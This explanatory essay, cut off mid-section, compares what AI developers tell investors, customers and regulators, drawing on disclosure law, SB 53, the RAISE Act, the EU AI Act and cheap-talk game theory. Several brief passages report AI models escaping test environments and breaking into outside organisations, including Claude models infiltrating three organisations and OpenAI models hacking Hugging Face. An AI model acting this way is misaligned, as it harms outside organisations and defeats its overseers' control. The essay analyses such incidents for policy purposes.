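# What AI developers tell investors and what they tell regulators

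## Which documents carry a developer's claims to investors, customers and regulators?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) are among the best-known American ones. Each describes the same models to investors, who ask what the models will earn, to customers, who ask what they can do, and to safety regulators, who ask what harm they could cause. Shareholders in American companies have had legal rights to information for decades, but comparable duties to report on the dangers of AI models are recent. The first EU duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California passed its law on frontier models a month later.

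In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of their testing environments and infiltrated three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That autumn it described the same sort of event to prospective shareholders as a risk, telling them that its models could act against a user's intent, for example by gaining access to third-party systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The share offering also mentioned the events that had already happened, citing recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) noted.

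A reader of both statements would still not know which Claude models were involved, whether their safeguards were switched on, whether Anthropic had fixed the fault before it sold the shares, or which statement it would be legally answerable for if one proved wrong. Knowing what each document is for helps answer these questions.

### Investors

A company that has not listed its shares raises money through private pitch decks, briefings and conversations, which outsiders learn of mainly through leaks. In October 2026 a source told Reuters that OpenAI had described faster growth to investors after the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model, with annualised revenue of $50 billion and a projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Nobody outside those meetings can check the figures or find out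 what, if anything, OpenAI said there about the model's dangers. Private briefings can affect valuations. Prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares had put a fair valuation at up to $2 trillion in early October, but cut it to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances.

Executives also make claims in interviews, essays and conference talks, which reach investors, customers and legislators alike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI might be only six to twelve months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors may take that as a forecast of a very powerful product, while legislators may take it as a reason to act.

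The most detailed account for investors is the prospectus, or Form S-1, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before first selling shares to the public. It begins as a private draft. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted one confidentially, in a short notice that gave neither the number of shares nor the price. Reuters obtained a version in September, which Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* described before the document was public. Anthropic filed publicly later in the autumn, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. The SEC therefore had months to read the prospectus before trading began, but the public had only weeks. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet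 Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), and it has no public prospectus to compare with its safety reports.

A prospectus makes the case for buying a company's shares, and its risk factors section lists what could harm the company and its shareholders. Outside lawyers do much of the drafting. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named Wilson Sonsini as the firm working on Anthropic's listing, and Cooley and Wachtell for OpenAI's. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's public filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's.

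The length of a company's list of risks is a poor guide to how worried it is. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The entries also tend to end with harm to the business. Anthropic wrote that a serious safety incident at any AI company could bring public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Such lists usually don't give probabilities, so readers can interpret them in opposite ways. CBS News found the warnings a stark contrast with the company's founding mission, while thezvi, a newsletter writer who follows AI safety, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

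After listing, a company files an annual report (Form 10-K) with updated risk factors, and shorter reports each quarter. Anthropic's first annual report is due in 2027. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have filed annual reports for years, but AI models are only one of their businesses, so their reports may give a paragraph to a danger that Anthropic's would discuss for pages.

### Customers

Customers mostly learn about a new model from the launch post, which the developer publishes on the day of release. The post usually includes a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare models. The developer picks the benchmarks, the rival models and often the test settings. The table helps a buyer decide whether to switch, but it is a weak basis for judging what the model does badly, since the developer has little reason to publish tests on which its model did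 worse than rivals.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must give documentation to businesses that build their own products on its model. The documentation must convey "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model (European Commission, *Article 53*). The developer may protect its trade secrets and doesn't have to give the documentation to anyone else. Under the same article, the general public is entitled only to a summary of the content used for training.

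### Regulators and the public

A system card is a report on one model's capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards, and the company's own research and safety staff usually write it. Developers were publishing system cards before any law required them to, and California has since made this kind of reporting mandatory.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than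 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

A large developer must publish two documents under State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. One is a frontier AI framework, a standing description of how the company approaches ten matters, among them:

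- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews whether they are adequate
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased models
- risks from its own internal use of its models

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The other document is a transparency report, which the developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Developers may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national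 security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

SB 53 also requires two kinds of filing to California's Office of Emergency Services and exempts both from the state's public records law, so the public cannot read them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Beginning in January 2027, the public will get an annual report with anonymised totals of incidents. Early in 2026 the Office had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

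The definition of an incident is narrower than the name suggests. Loss of control and theft of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. If a model breaks into another company's systems and injures nobody, the break-in counts only if the damage is catastrophic or if the model deceived its developer to get round monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers could well have no duty to report break-ins like the ones Anthropic disclosed in July.

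New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law word for word, including the provisions on the framework, the transparency report and the confidential summaries on internal use. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires them to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The statement identifies the developer, its larger owners and its contact persons, but does not describe what the models can do.

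In the EU, the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation results and give it to the Office on request, though some open-source models are exempt. Article 55 of the AI Act places additional duties on developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". They can meet these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter applies only to this small group, according to the European Commission. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report setting out the systemic risks it identified, its analysis and its mitigations, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Office must keep the information it obtains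 under these articles confidential. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The public thus sees documents that developers have edited for release, while most of what might contradict them sits in government files. California may change that. A state report of November 2026 proposed that licensed outside testers examine models and give regulators unredacted findings. But the recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

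### Lawmakers

Developers also address lawmakers and regulators in consultation responses, letters, posts and testimony, where they cite a model's dangers as reasons for or against a law. In August 2026, Engadget reported, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls. The request followed an incident in which OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such statements can end up in the law itself. California's legislature cited testimony from its hearings among the grounds for passing SB 53.

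| Channel | Usual author | Main reader | Public? | Question it answers | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch decks, private briefings | Executives, finance staff | Private investors | No | What could this company be worth? | Around funding rounds |
| Interviews, essays | Executives | Anyone | Yes | Where is the technology heading? | Any time |
| Prospectus, with risk factors | Management, lawyers, banks | Share buyers, SEC | Yes, after a confidential draft | What am I buying, and what could cost me money? | Before the first public share sale |
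| Annual report | Management, lawyers, auditors | Shareholders, SEC | Yes | What has changed for the business? | Yearly once listed |
| Launch post, benchmark table | Product and research staff | Customers | Yes | Is this model better than the one I use? | Day of release |
| EU documentation for businesses building on a model | Technical staff | Those businesses | No | What can it do, and where does it fail? | Kept up to date |
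| System card, SB 53 transparency report | Research and safety staff | Public, regulators | Yes, with redactions | What did the tests find, and what safeguards apply? | By release |
| SB 53 framework | Safety and policy staff | Public, regulators | Yes, with redactions | How does the company handle catastrophic risk? | Reviewed yearly |
| SB 53 summaries on internal use | Safety and legal staff | California's Office of Emergency Services | No | What could go wrong inside the company? | Normally every three months |
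| SB 53 incident reports | Safety and legal staff | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only as annual totals, from 2027 | What happened? | Within 15 days |
| RAISE Act filings (from January 2027) | Safety and legal staff | New York's Department of Financial Services, public | Framework and transparency report only | Much as in California, and who owns the developer? | Incidents within 72 hours |
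| EU technical documentation | Technical staff | AI Office | No | How did the company build and test the model? | On request |
| EU model report under the Code | Safety staff | AI Office | No | Which systemic risks remain, and why are they acceptable? | Before market entry |
| Lobbying, testimony | Policy staff, executives | Lawmakers | Mostly | What should the law require? | When a bill or inquiry is open |

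### Words that shift between documents

Inherent risk is the danger a system poses before safeguards, and residual risk is the danger that remains after them. Suppose an unprotected model gives useful help with 80 out of 100 requests for attack code, and a filter reduces that to 2. The inherent risk is high, and the residual risk is much lower as long as the filter holds. Readers who see only one of these numbers will form very different ideas of the model depending on which one they see. California's framework covers dangerous capabilities and the adequacy of safeguards under separate headings, which helps keep the two risks distinct. Anthropic's best-known sentence to investors, about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", came with a condition that readers easily miss. Boston 25 News reported that the company was writing about advanced AI systems in general, and what could happen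 if people built and ran them without enough safeguards and oversight. A system card finding of low risk for one safeguarded Claude model would address a different question.

A fact is material when it is important enough to affect someone's decision, and in American securities law that person is a reasonable investor. SB 53 refers to "material" risks and forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not define "material". The word most naturally means important to the people the law protects, in this case the public. An accident during internal testing could therefore worry California's emergency planners a good deal but barely affect earnings, and the planners could have no use for news that shareholders would find material, such as the loss of a large customer. New York's RAISE Act makes the distinction explicit by providing that a fall in the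 value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

"AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, is harder still to define, because people who use the term disagree about what would count. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed ranked levels of AGI, in which a "competent" system matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet that standard and still fall well short of OpenAI's. Any definition has to settle which tasks matter, which humans to compare with, and whether the system must do the job unsupervised or only pass a test. None of these questions has a technical answer, and companies have a reason to prefer one definition over another because the choice affects their money and reputation.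 An executive who tells investors that AGI is two years away without defining it has made a claim that is hard to check later. Lawmakers avoided the problem by using other criteria. California and New York count computing operations, while the EU considers whether a model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as worded in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*.

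## Why would the accounts differ, and when does a shared audience keep a speaker honest?

### What a developer gains from each belief

Investors pay more for a developer's shares when they believe its models are highly capable. The company can then raise the same amount while giving up less ownership, so even a developer with a mediocre model has a reason to describe it as a strong one. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) found that Chinese companies that scored high for AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims to investors or customers about a company's AI, had unusually high share returns shortly after the disclosure and unusually low ones later. Long-term institutional investors noticed the signs and sold, while short-term investors tended to buy into the companies with the strongest rhetoric. Exaggeration therefore seems to help most when a company needs money once and soon.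 Frontier developers raise money repeatedly, which should make them more careful, although the gain from one very large round could outweigh the damage to later ones.

Developers usually also gain when a regulator believes their models are safe, because the regulator then has less reason to delay a release, demand more tests or restrict how people use the model. They may publish more to keep regulation away. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) showed in a theoretical analysis that companies threatened with stricter disclosure rules volunteer extra information, mostly just enough to deter the rules. This motive could explain the early, voluntary system cards, but a sincere interest in safety would explain them equally well. Developers otherwise have little to gain from being open about danger. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that most of the world's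 largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, and argued that those that do get little credit and may invite criticism.

But a developer sometimes benefits when a regulator believes the danger is high, because the regulator may respond with rules that burden the developer's rivals more. A ban on releasing the most capable models as open source would not affect a company that never releases them that way. A licence with a high fixed fee would be harder for a small company to afford than for a large one. (California's SB 53 works the other way, since most of its duties apply only to large developers.) It is disputed whether developers talk up danger to win such rules, but some would benefit from them.

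### Farrell and Gibbons's two-audience game

A company that wants investors to believe one thing and a regulator to believe the opposite could tell each a different story in private, but this is harder when both are listening. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when a second audience makes a speaker more honest and when it makes the speaker less honest.

Cheap talk means claims that a speaker can make freely and the listener cannot verify. In the model with two audiences, only the speaker knows which of two states the world is in. Each audience chooses between two actions, one suited to each state. Both audiences want to choose the action that suits the true state, but the speaker may prefer that they choose the wrong one.

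Four numbers describe the speaker's incentives. The speaker receives v1 in state 1 and v2 in state 2 if the first audience acts correctly, and w1 in state 1 and w2 in state 2 if the second audience does. An audience that acts wrongly gives the speaker 0. Each number is therefore the speaker's gain when an audience knows the truth rather than being misled, and a negative number means that the speaker would rather mislead it. The speaker's total payoff is the sum of what it gets from the two audiences.

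Suppose the speaker talks to the first audience in private, and that audience believes what it hears. In state 1 the speaker gets v1 for telling the truth and 0 for lying, so it tells the truth if v1 is at least 0. In state 2 it tells the truth if v2 is at least 0. The speaker is honest in both states only if both conditions hold. If v2 is negative, for instance, the speaker will claim to be in state 1 even when it is in state 2, and a sensible audience will stop relying on the claim. The same reasoning applies to the second audience, with w1 and w2.

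In public the speaker makes one statement to both. In state 1 the truth now earns v1 + w1 and a lie still earns 0. Honest talk is therefore possible in public if

v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

A speaker who would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together, since neither audience gives them a reason to lie. A speaker who would lie to one audience separately may still be honest with both together, if the gain from being honest with the other audience outweighs the loss. This leaves five possible cases, shown here with invented payoffs.

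| Case | Honest in private? | Honest in public? | First audience (v1, v2) | Second audience (w1, w2) | Public totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | With both | Yes | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 5, 3 |
| One-sided discipline | With one | Yes | (5, 4) | (−2, −1) | 3, 3 |
| Mutual discipline | With neither | Yes | (6, −4) | (−3, 5) | 3, 1 |
| Subversion | With one | No | (2, 1) | (3, −4) | 5, −3 |
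| No communication | With neither | No | (6, −4) | (3, −2) | 9, −6 |

Farrell and Gibbons illustrate one-sided discipline and subversion with an established company that could speak honestly to investors in private but would always try to scare off a potential rival. If the company cares more about raising capital, it will speak honestly in public, and the rival will learn something it could never have learned in private. If the company cares more about keeping the rival out, nobody can trust its public statements, not even the investors it would have told the truth in private. Similarly, the writer of a recommendation letter may be less frank if the candidate will read it.

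Subversion matters for the filings California keeps confidential, because they are a form of private talk. A developer might describe an internal accident frankly to the state's Office of Emergency Services but play it down in a document that shareholders could read, so making every filing public would not necessarily lead developers to report more honestly in all of them.

In mutual discipline, a speaker would mislead either audience alone but tells the truth when both hear the same statement. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands from its union, so it would like the rating agency to think it is rich and the union to think it is poor. Neither has any reason to believe what the company tells it privately, but both may be able to believe a public statement.

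### An invented developer

The mutual discipline row of the table can also describe a developer that has just trained a new AI model. In state 1 the model is powerful and dangerous, and in state 2 it is weak. Investors can pay a high or low price, and a regulator can impose strict or light rules. The numbers are invented.

| The model is | Gain if investors know | Gain if the regulator knows | Gain if both know |
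|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and dangerous | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Weak | −4 | 5 | 1 |

When the developer talks only to investors, admitting that a model is weak lowers its payoff by 4, so it would call any model powerful. Investors can work this out and will ignore the claim. When it talks only to the regulator, admitting that a model is dangerous lowers its payoff by 3, so it would call any model weak, and the regulator has no reason to listen either.

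When investors and the regulator hear the same account, developers do better by telling the truth, whether their model is weak or powerful. A developer with a weak model could gain 4 from investors by exaggerating, but would lose 5 because the regulator would impose strict rules that the model did not need. A developer with a powerful model could save 3 with the regulator by playing it down, but would lose 6 from investors.

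The result depends on how much the developer can gain or lose from investors compared with the regulator. If a large share sale triples the investor payoffs, the totals become 18 − 3 = 15 for the powerful model and −12 + 5 = −7 for the weak one. The developer with the weak model now exaggerates in public and accepts the strict rules that follow. In this example, both kinds of developer are honest only if the investor payoffs are between half and one and a quarter times their original size. Above that range, developers with weak models exaggerate, and below it, developers with powerful models play them down because the regulator's reaction matters more to them than the share price. A company may therefore be honest in public in an ordinary year but not just before it sells shares, when the most money depends on what it says.

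Discipline also fails if the regulator's reaction changes direction. Suppose a reputation for danger wins the developer favourable rules, so that its payoffs with the regulator are 3 and −2 instead of −3 and 5. The public totals are then 9 and −6. A developer with a weak model now gives matching false accounts to both audiences. It tells investors that the model is powerful so that they will pay more, and it tells the regulator that the model is dangerous so that the rules will hurt rivals.

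This limits how well a cross-audience check, which compares what a company tells different audiences, can show whether either account is reliable. Agreement between the accounts is good evidence only if the two audiences reward opposite claims. Investors and legislators both heard Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents seizing the internet. If he expected legislators to respond with rules that would hurt Anthropic, the warning went against the company's interests and deserves more belief. If he expected rules that would hurt rivals more, both audiences would have rewarded the warning whether it was true or not. He may also simply have believed it. Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation and other reasons to tell the truth against one's own interests, so their game can show when a claim deserves trust on incentives alone, but not that a claim is false.

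### Saying nothing

Even when honest public talk is possible, the developer may not want it. Farrell and Gibbons found that their game always has another equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, in which the speaker says nothing informative and the audiences act on what they already believed. Whether a speaker prefers this depends on what the audiences do without new information.

Suppose everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that the invented developer's model is powerful. Investors afraid of missing a winner might pay the high share price if they thought the chance was above 10%, while a cautious regulator might impose strict rules only if it thought the chance was above 50%. If the developer keeps quiet, it gets a high share price and light rules. With a powerful model, it earns 6 by staying quiet and 3 by telling the truth. With a weak model, it earns 5 instead of 1. Farrell and Gibbons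 expected a speaker in this position to refuse to speak in public, though it might still make uninformative statements in private.

A developer does not have this reason for silence when investors and the regulator would guess the same way about its model. If both would assume the model is weak, for example, a developer with a powerful model would want to correct them, and a developer with a weak model would lose nothing by telling the truth. Public silence is therefore most tempting when investors are excited about AI and regulators are not yet worried. Laws that require a prospectus or a transparency report rule out complete silence, but a developer can still fill the document with statements too general to inform anyone.

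Spiegel and Spulber (1997), in *Capital Structure with Countervailing Incentives*, found a similar problem for companies whose prices a regulator sets. Such a company wants investors to think its costs are low, so they expect high profits, but wants the regulator to think its costs are high, so it allows higher prices. They studied what outsiders could learn from the company's mix of debt and shares, which costs more to choose than a statement does to make. When the investment was large, low-cost and high-cost companies chose the same mix, so the mix revealed nothing about their costs. When it was small or medium, they could choose different mixes. Opposed incentives can therefore lead a company either to reveal the facts or to hide them from everyone.

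### "Very capable and well controlled"

Farrell and Gibbons gave their speaker only one fact to report. A frontier developer reports at least two: how capable its model is and how well the safeguards work. It can escape the dilemma by describing the model as "very capable and well controlled", which pleases both audiences. Investors hear about a strong product that is unlikely to end in lawsuits, and the regulator hears that the danger has already been dealt with.

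The claim about safeguards can have its own invented payoffs. If the safeguards work, the developer gains 2 when investors know it and 4 when the regulator does. If they don't work, it loses 2 when investors find out and 4 when the regulator does. When both audiences know the truth, the totals are 6 and −6, so a developer with faulty safeguards says they work, whether it is speaking to investors, the regulator or both. Speaking to both at once does not discourage the lie, because telling the truth to either would leave the developer worse off.

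A regulator's trust in the safeguards also gives a developer less reason to be honest about capability. In the original example, a developer with a weak model admitted it because exaggerating would have brought strict rules that cost it 5. A regulator who trusts the safeguards may apply light rules even to a powerful model, which removes that cost. The developer then exaggerates, because investors would still pay it 4 for doing so. A fully rational regulator would restore the original discipline by ignoring unverifiable safeguard claims that every developer has a reason to make, but real regulators may be more trusting.

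A cross-audience check should work better on inherent risk than on residual risk, because investors and regulators often give a developer opposite incentives when it describes what a model can do without safeguards, but both want to hear that the safeguards work. Readers of a system card therefore need some other reason to believe its claims about safeguards, such as an outside test.

### Claims that someone can prove

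Outside tests change the effect of a shared audience. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) compares public and private communication when a speaker can certify statements, so that the listener can be sure they are true. In this setting, mutual discipline disappears. Koessler also found a new case, mutual subversion, in which both audiences learn everything when the speaker addresses them privately but not when it addresses them publicly.

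The invented developer shows roughly why a shared audience adds nothing when developers can prove how powerful their models are. If it can prove its model is powerful, it will show investors the proof. Investors will assume that a developer without proof has a weak model, so they learn the truth either way. The regulator can reason in the opposite direction and treat a model as dangerous unless its developer proves it is weak. Both audiences therefore learn the truth in private.

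Publicity can make things worse if the payoffs change to (6, −8) with investors and (−9, 5) with the regulator. The developer now loses 3 overall if both audiences know the truth, whether its model is powerful or weak. In private the earlier reasoning still holds, because investors can take silence as a sign of weakness while the regulator takes it as a sign of danger. But both audiences see a public silence, so they should draw the same conclusion from it. If they conclude that the model is weak, a developer with a powerful model will stay silent, since it then earns 0 instead of −3. If they conclude that the model is powerful, a developer with a weak model will stay silent for the same reason. Koessler found that the speaker is always better off with public communication under mutual subversion, so a developer that prefers to publish everything in one document is not necessarily being open.

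Comparing accounts is therefore most useful for claims that nobody can check directly. Once a trusted tester has confirmed how often a safeguard fails, a regulator can rely on the test and has less need to know what the company told its shareholders.

In practice, many claims can't be proved but cost the company money to make. Farrell and Gibbons describe companies in the inflationary 1970s that were reluctant to switch to an accounting method that would have lowered both their reported profits and their taxes. One explanation is that they wanted the stock market to see higher profits. Their reports weren't cheap talk, since the reported profit changed the tax bill. Similarly, if a developer's safety framework promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of capability, announcing that a model has reached that level commits the developer to paying for them. Lawsuits are another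 cost. *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms*, a theoretical paper in the *Accounting Review*, concluded that the threat of shareholder litigation can combine with pressure from investors and competitors to make voluntary disclosures more credible, but only under certain circumstances.

### Rivals, and the use of vague language

A developer's rivals also read its public statements. Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, analysed a company that privately learns how strong demand for its product will be and wants to raise money from investors while a competitor listens. Raghunandan (2015) explains the analysis in lecture slides titled *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*. Investors pay a fixed sum for a share of the company and accept a smaller share if they expect higher profits, so the company wants them to believe that demand is high. But the competitor produces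 less if it expects low demand, which leaves more of the market to the company, so the company wants the competitor to believe that demand is low.

Neither investors nor the competitor will believe what the company says in private, because it would always exaggerate demand to investors and understate it to the competitor. In public, the two temptations can offset each other, but if the amount of capital is too large, the company thinks only of investors, and if it's too small, only of the competitor. The invented developer's honesty also depended on a middle range.

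In Gigler's model, even an informative public statement gives only a range for demand, because the company can't credibly give an exact figure. Prospectuses are often vague about danger too, and seldom put a probability on it. On Gigler's account, a broad statement could be the most that a company under opposing pressures can credibly make, even if readers take it as evasion. But the lawyers who draft prospectuses have simpler reasons to avoid numbers, so the theory doesn't show that any particular vague sentence is honest.

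Some field evidence suggests that competition restrains exaggeration. *The impacts of product market competition on the quantity and quality of voluntary disclosures* (Li, 2010) found that companies facing more competition made less optimistic profit forecasts and less pessimistic investment forecasts. The effect was weaker for industry leaders, so it may also be weaker for frontier developers. Profit forecasts are also easier to check afterwards than claims about how a model might be misused.

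*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) extends Farrell and Gibbons's analysis from two states to a continuous scale, so that a speaker can be partly informative. In its simplest example, the state lies between 0 and 1, and each listener's bias is the difference between the action it wants and the one the speaker wants. A speaker addressing two listeners in public behaves as if facing one listener with their average bias. If the biases are −1/2 and 1/2, the average is 0 and the speaker can reveal everything in public, although it could reveal nothing to either listener in private. If the biases are 0 and 1/2, the average of 1/4 is too large for any informative public statement, although the speaker would tell the unbiased listener everything in private. An investor and a regulator with opposite biases would therefore make a better joint audience than a sympathetic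 regulator and a very demanding investor.

### When the audiences hear different things

These results about public talk all assume that both audiences receive the same message. Developers are rarely in that situation for long, because they can publish a careful document for everyone and then add to it in a private briefing. Goltsman and Pavlov found that mixing public and private messages often lets a speaker convey more information than either kind alone. Private briefings therefore needn't be deceptive, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell what investors relied on.

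A company can also separate its audiences without keeping anything secret. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes companies that use legally cautious language in annual reports while making bolder claims about AI in promotional videos, investor events and social media. The paper uses this description to justify building detection software, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. But if it is common, a regulator who reads only the annual report and an investor who watches only the video are not a shared audience, even though each could look up the other source.

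Private pitches have another advantage for a company that needs to convince only some of its listeners. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) showed that a speaker can gain credibility by telling the truth to some people while lying to others. The same idea could apply to a funding round in which a developer needs money from 20 of 100 investors, each of whom thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is powerful. If the model is powerful, the developer tells all 100. If the model is weak, the developer tells 20 randomly chosen investors that it is powerful and tells the other 80 the truth.

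An investor who hears that the model is powerful should now put the chance that it is at about 56%. Each investor hears this message every time it is true but only one time in five when it is false. If better-than-even odds are enough for them to invest, the developer fills its round every time, even with a weak model. The scheme works only if investors don't compare messages, since a single conversation between two of them could expose it. By contrast, *Going Public* (2026), a theoretical paper on group decisions, concludes that a speaker who needs a group's joint approval can achieve with public messages every outcome that private ones could produce. Investors in a funding round mostly decide separately, which brings them closer to Salcedo's case.

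### Do people behave this way?

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students. In each round a computer tossed a virtual coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails" and was free to lie. Each receiver saw only the message and chose between two actions. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, with six different sets of payoffs, and then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which the sender had to send both receivers the same message. Each three-player game combined two of the earlier two-player games, so Battaglini and Makarov could measure the effect of adding a second receiver. The computer reassigned partners and roles every round, and the students earned between about $25 and $33 each.

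Messages that carry no information will match the coin half the time, so the theory predicts 50% truth-telling where honest communication is impossible and 100% where it is possible.

| Case | Truthful messages to each receiver alone | Truthful messages in public | Prediction in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% and 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 100% |
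| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 50% |
| No communication | 72% and 63% | 56% | 50% |

Mutual discipline produced the largest change. In one two-player game, the sender always earned more if the receiver chose action B, and in the other, always earned more if the receiver chose action A. Senders often lied in both games, but they told the truth 94% of the time when they had to address the two receivers together. Subversion was weaker than predicted, as senders stayed truthful in 80% of rounds when the theory predicted their messages would become worthless. Still, in all ten comparisons between a two-player game and its three-player version, senders' behaviour matched the theory's prediction of a rise, a fall or no significant change.

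Receivers were less reliable. In the two private games of the mutual discipline case, they believed the sender 81% and 85% of the time, although the messages were almost useless. Regulators who hear in private that a developer's safeguards work could make the same mistake, though they have more experience and more at stake than the students in the experiment.

Receivers made the opposite mistake under one-sided discipline. The receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's believed only 17% of the public messages, although 92% were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these players looked at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver. That would explain why a second listener didn't increase their trust, but not why trust fell so far below the 56% they had shown as the only receiver. Receivers made fewer mistakes in later rounds and improved fastest in the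 games they found hardest.

In a second experiment, reported in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment*, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues also found that public communication made speakers more honest, but by much less than the theory predicts.

In both the theory and the Princeton experiment, receivers know the sender's payoffs, including what the sender stands to gain from the other receiver. Investors and regulators lack this information. For example, an investor who reads a developer's public warning about danger has to guess whether the developer expects regulators to punish or reward it for the warning, and by how much.

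## What does the law punish in each channel?

Outsiders can't see most of what a developer gains or loses from a claim, but they can look up the legal penalty for a false one. A false sentence in a prospectus can cost a company billions of dollars even if its writers all believed it, while the same sentence in a letter to a legislator would probably cost nothing. Claims generally deserve more trust where the penalty for a false one is higher, but readers also have to allow for the law treating some kinds of falsehood much more harshly than others.

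### The prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. A company is liable if the filing contained an untrue statement of a material fact on the day it took effect. It is also liable for leaving out a material fact that SEC rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

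Directors, the executives who sign the filing and the banks that underwrite the offering are also liable, but they can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the filing was true. Auditors are liable for the parts they certify. They all therefore have their own reasons to question what management wants to write.

Buyers can recover the fall in the value of their shares. Someone who paid $100 for a share that is worth $70 when they sue can claim $30, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. No buyer can recover more than the offering price. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, so in theory it could owe about that much. Real settlements are far smaller because shares rarely become worthless and most cases never reach a verdict.

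### Everything else investors hear

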